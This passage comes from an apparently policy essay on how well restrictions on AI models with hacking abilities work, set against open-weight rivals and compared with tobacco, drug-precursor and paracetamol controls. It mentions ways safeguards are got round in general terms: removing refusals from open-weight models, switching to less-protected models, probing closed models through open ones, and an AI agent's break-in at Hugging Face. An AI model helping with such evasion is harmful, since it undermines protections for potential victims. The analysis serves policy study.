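Firefox and Chrome now update weekly. Moving from monthly to weekly releases would cut exposure by 85% against an attacker who needs two days, but some of that gain would be lost if better models cut that time to half a day. Ament and colleagues advise developers to ship faster, to keep fixes private until they are ready to release, and to avoid publishing fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. Keeping fixes private may not protect developers for long, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out what a Windows update fixed from the compiled program alone.

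Users install updates more slowly than the formula assumes, and some equipment never gets updated. TrustedSec's *mythos memory loss and the part infosec keeps missing* lists outdated devices and long-public flaws among the everyday problems that matter more to most organisations than newly discovered flaws. For a hospital that can't update an old machine, every published fix makes matters worse by revealing the flaw to attackers, and a search that finds 10,000 flaws will eventually lead to many published fixes.

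A delay helps most with flaws that developers fix and users patch before it ends. In May, few attackers had a model that could turn a published fix into an attack overnight, so a fix that reached users by the summer was fairly safe to publish. By September, anyone could download such a model. Epoch AI makes no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

### Would an open Mythos have been survivable?

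In early October, before PHP2Shell, Nathan Lambert argued on his blog Interconnects that the restriction on Mythos had not been necessary. If Anthropic had accidentally released the weights in April, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks, but that this would have looked like an acceleration of existing trends. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability people had feared, and little seemed to have changed even though its weights had been public for over a month.

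Lambert was responding to some strong warnings. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got it, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos. Anthropic said only that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert's position had been milder in April than in October. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* dismissed earlier scares about open models but conceded that this one was harder to judge, because attacks on computer systems were a present danger.

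In October, Lambert and his colleague Florian Brand asked on their podcast whether they had been wrong (Lambert 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*). On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it, and that he was not a security expert. He now thought "fine" was too cheerful a word for the expensive and turbulent change he expected in how companies build and maintain software. He saw little separating a future in which technology companies have to work extra hard on security from one in which public infrastructure goes down.

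Some critics replied that people worried about AI safety had never predicted a true disaster. Lambert answered that the public and the federal government had understood them to be predicting one. His point about the tone of the debate is fair, and Wiblin's remark supports it, but it isn't evidence of what an open Mythos would have done.

GLM-5.3 came out after defenders had used Mythos for nearly five months, which weakens Lambert's evidence. If September was quiet because Glasswing's partners had already fixed the most dangerous flaws, then the restriction Lambert thinks unnecessary worked. If Mythos had been released openly in April, attackers could have used it on software that nobody had yet searched with a model that strong.

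It is also hard to tell whether September was quiet. Investigators may never learn that an attacker used a downloaded model, and victims can take months to notice a break-in. Even if nothing happened that month, one quiet month is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 wasn't dangerous. Suppose the chance of a visible disaster in a given month is 30% if the model is dangerous and 10% if it isn't. Someone who initially put the chance that it was dangerous at 50% should still put it at 44% after a quiet month.

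TrustedSec argues that most organisations lose money to stolen passwords, deceptive emails and old flaws, and that criminals who can already get in that way don't need to discover new flaws. If so, Lambert may still be right, and an open Mythos would have added less harm than its test scores suggest. But a count of ordinary break-ins would then hardly change even if a few capable groups were using the model to do something much worse.

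October's turmoil doesn't settle the question the other way. Maintainers disclose more flaws when more people look for them, and defenders with strong models were looking hard, so a rise in disclosures can mean that software is getting safer. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to break-ins were overstretched, which Lambert reads as a sign that the system was working. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions, but thieves were robbing such exchanges long before GLM-5.3 was released. Nobody has shown that an open-weight model caused either the strain on the specialists or the suspected theft.

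Researchers could get a better answer by running GLM-5.3 on important programs as they stood in April and again as they stood in late August, and counting the flaws it finds in each. If it finds 200 in the April versions and 140 of those are still there in August, developers fixed 30% of them during the delay. Comparing programs that Glasswing covered with similar ones it didn't would show how much of this was due to Glasswing rather than routine maintenance. The main difficulty is that GLM-5.3's training data may include some of the published fixes, which would make the repaired flaws easier for it to find.

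### What restrictions cost defenders

The safeguards that delay attackers also block some defenders. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, closed models refused to help the company's responders analyse the evidence, so they used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. Z.ai had released it only on 16 June, and a few months earlier the best open-weight substitute would have been weaker.

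The formula for misusers can be adapted to count this loss. Suppose that attackers would do 100 units of harm without a restriction, and that the restriction cuts this by 37 units, as in the earlier example of a model with a good open-weight rival. Suppose also that defenders would have used the same model to prevent 60 units of other harm, that safeguards block 30% of this work, and that half of the blocked work goes ahead on an equally good substitute. Defenders then fail to prevent 9 units of harm (60 × 0.3 × 0.5), and the restriction's net benefit is 28 units. If trusted access cuts the blocked share of defensive work to 5%, this loss falls to 1.5 units. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a restriction can seriously damage defence and still be worth having, and that most of the damage may be avoidable.

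Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues instead that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders by giving defenders the same class of tools that attackers can reach. The company hosts open models, so it has an interest in this view. Its own experience in July supports the claim about defenders. But an open-weight model also gives attackers those tools, and a criminal can use a new exploit the day they get it, while a company may need weeks to repair every system it runs.

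Trusted access seems a better remedy for firms that know in advance they will need it. Calif, for example, used it to find the PHP flaws with a leading closed model. It is much less useful to a company that discovers a break-in and has never applied. Maintainers of free software may not apply either, although many companies depend on their work. AI developers could reduce the problem by approving incident-response teams before an emergency, or by finding a way to vet them within hours.

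Giving more organisations access also raises the risk of a leak. If each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking a dangerous finding over some period, 40 organisations have a 33% chance of at least one leak. Adding the 70 more that Anthropic wanted to admit would raise that chance to 67%. The leaked PHP video shows that even a well-meaning organisation can alert attackers. But 110 organisations can search and repair far more software than 40, and 40 seem unlikely to finish the work in five months.

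Access restrictions also hinder honest users outside security. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) gives the example of a model whose developer removes its knowledge of virology or filters out questions about it. That might hinder a bioterrorist, but it would also hinder students and scientists trying to fight disease. The paper argues that a society prepared for a capability can restrict it less.

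### Losing sight of the users

When a user switches from a closed model to one on his own machine, the developer can no longer see what he does. In the Hugging Face case this did no harm. The loss of oversight matters more with criminals, whom a developer might otherwise have banned or reported to the police. Stamos warned that once open-weight models caught up, every ransomware gang could find and exploit flaws without leaving traces for investigators.

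Gomes argues that restrictions are likely to push demand into places with less oversight when people have no supervised alternative. If a government or company offers one, such as subsidised use of a monitored cloud service, more people will stay where auditors can see them, though those determined to avoid oversight will still leave. Gomes also proposes building controls into AI chips so that a chip could prove what it was running, but concedes that older chips without them would be a problem.

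Some employers have reached a similar conclusion about their own staff. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), an interview study of organisations that run critical infrastructure, found that a few had blocked public AI tools soon after ChatGPT appeared. More commonly, organisations monitored which tools employees used and what data they uploaded. Several had chosen this over strict blocking because they wanted to see what employees were doing and steer them towards approved tools. But an employer, unlike an AI developer, controls its users' computers, knows their names and can discipline them, and few of them mean any harm.

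Whether a developer should let a suspicious user continue under observation depends on how good his alternatives are. Suppose 90% of blocked misusers would switch to a substitute and do 80% as much harm with it as they would have done with the closed model, unmonitored. Blocking them leaves 72% of the harm, so letting them stay is better if monitoring can prevent more than 28% of it. Now suppose only 60% would switch, and they would do a quarter as much harm. Blocking then leaves 15%, and monitoring would have to prevent more than 85% to do better. The case for monitoring misusers instead of blocking them is therefore stronger for abilities that open-weight models already have, such as writing simple malware, than for abilities that only the newest closed models have, which are the ones developers restrict most.

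Most of what the public knows about criminal use of AI also comes from monitoring, since developers base their misuse reports largely on their own logs. As open-weight models improve and more misusers move to them, those reports could describe fewer cases each year even if misuse stayed the same or grew.

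## How far the evidence from tobacco and alcohol applies to AI

The Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Implications of Raising the Minimum Age of Legal Access* (2015) used studies of the drinking age to assess a higher smoking age in the United States, because few places had tried one. It took the studies as evidence that a higher age would reduce smoking, but warned against assuming that smoking would fall by the same amount as drinking had. AI differs from cigarettes much more than alcohol does, so the switching share of two-fifths to four-fifths for young smokers can't be used to estimate how many hackers will switch. The reasons why people switched or stopped may still apply, but only where AI works in a similar way.

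### Cigarettes and models compared

Cigarettes are used up, so a 19-year-old who supplies ten minors with a packet a week has to buy ten packets every week. Raising the minimum purchase age to 21 probably worked partly by making such suppliers harder to find. But one person who removes the refusals from an open-weight model can supply the modified model to everyone who wants it, so reducing the number of suppliers achieves little unless it removes all of them. Gomes argues more generally that controls on distribution work less well for digital goods that people can copy.

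Downloaded models, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes as having "no undo button", also don't get used up as cigarettes do. If minors could get no more cigarettes from tomorrow, they would soon run out, but people who had already downloaded a model could keep using it after it was restricted. This counts against restricting abilities that people can already download.

Smokers also need a steady supply, while one success may be enough for an attacker. If each attempt to get something succeeds with probability q, a smoker who makes n attempts gets nq packets on average. An attacker who needs to succeed only once has a chance of

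1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose a restriction halves q, the chance that an attempt succeeds, from 0.4 to 0.2, and a smoker and an attacker each make ten attempts. The smoker gets an average of two packets instead of four, but the attacker's chance of getting at least one answer falls only from 99% to 89%. This difference matters most when the attacker wants only one answer. A scam business that sends thousands of messages a day needs a model for months, so repeated interruptions can disrupt its work much as they disrupt a smoker's supply.

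Most of the harm from youth smoking falls on the smokers themselves, and no single smoker accounts for much of the total, so the number who stop is a fair guide to how much harm a law prevents. With some AI harms, a few people could do most of the damage, and their victims would be strangers. A restriction could therefore stop most would-be attackers and still prevent little of the harm. Smokers who find cigarettes a nuisance to get also have their own health as a reason to quit, while attackers have no similar reason to give up.

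This makes the percentages from tobacco less relevant, but a weak restriction can still be useful. If an attack would kill a million people, a restriction that cuts its yearly chance from 10 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000 saves 100 lives a year on average, even though it prevents only one in ten such attacks.

A shop selling tobacco or alcohol can usually check a customer's age from an ID card, but no document shows what someone intends to do with an exploit. Suppose 100,000 people ask a model to help write exploits, and 100 of them are criminals. A screen that blocks 95% of the criminals and 5% of everyone else will stop 95 criminals and 4,995 honest users. Fewer than 2% of the people it blocks are criminals, and a developer that wants to block fewer honest users has to let more criminals through. Trusted access partly avoids this problem by checking facts that applicants can prove, such as their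 employer.

Social norms also help to enforce an age limit. Some people comply because they respect the law, and others come to disapprove of teenage smoking because it is illegal. The Institute of Medicine calls this the law's "declarative" effect. Between 1996 and 2013, the share of American 8th-graders who thought they could easily get cigarettes fell from 77% to 50%. The Institute's committee thought such answers might partly reflect norms and how willing teenagers were to look for cigarettes, as well as the supply.

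Something similar could happen with sexual deepfakes. A boy who asks a chatbot for a fake nude of a classmate may take a refusal as a sign that this is wrong, though his friends' opinion probably matters more. This is a guess, because the deepfake studies discussed earlier did not measure it. A refusal is probably less likely to influence a ransomware gang in this way, since its members already know they are breaking the law and their peers are other criminals.

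The lag in capability between open-weight and closed models is the one difference from tobacco that clearly favours AI restrictions, and for any one ability it lasts only until open-weight models catch up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers can use open-weight models to look for weaknesses in similar closed models, which may help them get past the closed models' defences. Tobacco carries no similar risk, since getting a cigarette from a friend doesn't help a minor buy cigarettes in a shop.

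### Casual misuse

The analogy works best for people who misuse AI repeatedly, without much skill or planning, such as someone who makes fake nudes of acquaintances or a beginner who writes scam messages. Like many young smokers, they may want a small reward often but be unwilling to go to much trouble for it, so the committee's argument about the trouble of getting cigarettes should apply to them too. The committee cites research suggesting that such "search-time costs" matter even for heroin, which is so expensive that buyers might be expected to care only about the price.

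The main objection to applying this evidence to AI is that an AI user may have to search only once. If a teenager spends half an hour finding someone to buy each packet of cigarettes and smokes 50 packets a year, he spends 25 hours a year searching. Someone who takes three hours to find and install an unrestricted model can then use it for years. The restriction stops only people who won't spend the three hours or don't know that they could get such a model. There may be many of them, since most of the internet addresses that reached the seized booter sites had visited only one such site. But casual misusers who do switch to an unrestricted model are more likely to keep using it than teenagers who rely on a friend are to keep getting cigarettes.

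### Determined attackers and rare disasters

A state-backed team is unlikely to abandon an operation because a chatbot refused to help. The smoking studies average over thousands of people, so they would not show how a few exceptionally determined people behaved. One of the best studies of Tobacco 21 laws found no effect on regular smoking among students in their last year of school, which also gives little reason for optimism. If the analogy holds, restrictions are likely to work worst against the most committed misusers.

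Defenders of restrictions can reply that making attackers switch is worthwhile if the substitute is worse or arrives late. This is a good reply when hacking needs the strongest models, but the tobacco evidence doesn't support it, because r was close to 1.

Researchers also can't count rare disasters as they count smokers. *Beyond the Binary* notes that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by early 2026, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety. If disasters happened at random, averaging one a year, there would still be a 5% chance (e⁻³) of none in three years. Three years without a disaster also wouldn't show that restrictions work.

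### When one developer restricts and another does not

In the Massachusetts trial, better compliance by shops didn't reduce teenage smoking, apparently because smokers knew where else to get cigarettes. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that attackers could similarly shop around among AI models.

The equivalent of a shop that still sells to minors is any source of a model good enough for the task, provided that blocked users know about the model and can get it to help. For scam messages or simple malware, these sources include poorly protected closed models, open-weight models, resellers and copies already downloaded. For the newest hacking abilities, the only sources may be one or two companies. In that case, one developer can cut off most of the supply, which a single tobacco shop could not do.

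Suppose five models can do a task and four of their developers restrict them. If everyone they block moves to the fifth model and does 90% as much harm with it, harm falls by 10%. If the fifth developer then imposes the same restriction, and the next-best model allows only 30% of the original harm, the total reduction is 70%, of which 60 percentage points come from the fifth restriction.

This example assumes that every misuser keeps looking until he finds a model that will help. A casual misuser who knows only one chatbot might stop at the first refusal, so partial compliance could still prevent some misuse. One study that the committee reviewed found that several restrictions on young people's access to tobacco, each with only a small effect alone, together reduced later smoking among women but not men.

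Governments may also leave some suppliers out of their risk reviews. The US government's review of AI risks excludes open-weight models, and Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association to prevent limits on Chinese open models. These models do help competition, but a review that excludes open-weight models can't show how much misuse would move to them.

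One careless AI developer can also weaken the others' safeguards. A tobacconist's legal duty stays the same when the shop next door sells to minors, but AI companies set many of their own rules. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all consider how much risk their models add beyond the risk from competitors' models. According to OpenAI's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a rival without comparable safeguards could limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards reduce risk.

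OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements in that situation. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, then announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's. There is a good reason for this, because a restriction prevents little misuse when s·r is close to 1 and still gets in the way of honest users. But if every company judges itself against the others, they could all loosen their safeguards in small steps, none of which seems to add much risk. OpenAI's promise to keep stronger safeguards than a careless rival would slow this process, but not stop it if the rival kept loosening its own.

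### Drug precursors

Limits on drug precursors, the chemicals used to make illegal drugs, may be a better comparison for organised misuse. The chemicals have legal uses, and those trying to get them are often criminal businesses. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions and judged 14 of the interventions effective. The 1995 figures below come from Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, and the others from the review.

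| American measure | What happened | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on heroin ingredients, 1989 | Price up 93%, purity down 40% | 2 to 5 years |
| Action against suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients, 1995 | Price tripled, hospital admissions halved | Price 4 months, admissions about 18 months |
| Control of a chemical used to make cocaine, 2006 | Share of people using cocaine in the past year down 32% | Little or no recovery over 8 years of data |

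The successful measures took away an ingredient that producers needed and couldn't quickly replace. Methamphetamine recovered fastest, probably because its makers could change the recipe or move production elsewhere. The cocaine result is so large that Giommoni and colleagues want researchers to check whether other countries that import South American cocaine saw a similar fall.

Limits on pharmacy sales of medicines that can be made into methamphetamine were less useful. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimated that the limits cut the number of laboratories operating in a state by 36%. According to the review, the drug's price and use did not change, because large producers didn't depend on pharmacies. Counting closed laboratories would therefore have overstated the effect of the limits, and a developer that counts banned accounts could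 similarly overestimate how much it has reduced misuse.

Another study in the review found that these controls more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States, but imports from Mexico then cancelled 62% to 83% of the effect on its price. Measured by price, s·r was therefore about 0.6 to 0.8. Chinese open-weight models could undercut American restrictions in the same way, and users can download them instead of having to smuggle them in.

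Restrictions can also change who supplies the market. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found no clear health benefit from precursor controls in the Czech Republic, but growing involvement by organised crime. The booter seizures may similarly have driven out mainly the less committed operators.

But producers use up precursors and have to buy more, as smokers do with cigarettes. The comparison therefore fits the physical supplies misusers need, such as synthetic DNA, better than it fits a model they can copy.

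### Painkiller pack sizes

In 1998 the UK limited the number of tablets that shops and pharmacies could sell in one pack of paracetamol, a common painkiller. Adults could still buy it, but they were likely to have less of it at home. In *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research*, Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith (2013) estimated that there were 765 fewer deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales over the next 11 years than expected from earlier trends, a fall of 43%, or 36% on a more cautious assumption.

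In Oxford, however, overdoses that brought people to hospital did not fall. They averaged 567 a year before the change and 602 afterwards. The team had earlier found that people took fewer tablets, so the law may have made overdoses less deadly without making them less common. In the formula, this would be a fall in r with little change in s. Oxford may not be typical, because *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* cites a review in which hospital admissions for self-poisoning fell by 11% to 31% in five of six studies.

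Researchers disagree about how many lives the law saved. *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* (Buckley and Gunnell, 2007) discusses a study in which deaths fell from 212 a year to 154. That study found little evidence that the law was the cause, and deaths from other drugs were falling too. Gunnell and colleagues found better evidence, a sudden drop for paracetamol alone when the law took effect, but the drop disappeared when they dated the change nine months earlier, when the new packs began to appear. They could not estimate how many people had turned to other methods, though total suicides also fell over the period.

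The law limiting paracetamol pack sizes probably helped because many people who overdose act on impulse and take what they have at home. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* reports that most had planned the overdose only very briefly. This makes pack sizes a reasonable comparison for AI misuse in a moment of anger, such as making a fake image after a quarrel. A chatbot that gives only limited help at a time might reduce the harm even if it doesn't refuse the request. But an attacker who plans for weeks has time to collect help in pieces from several models.
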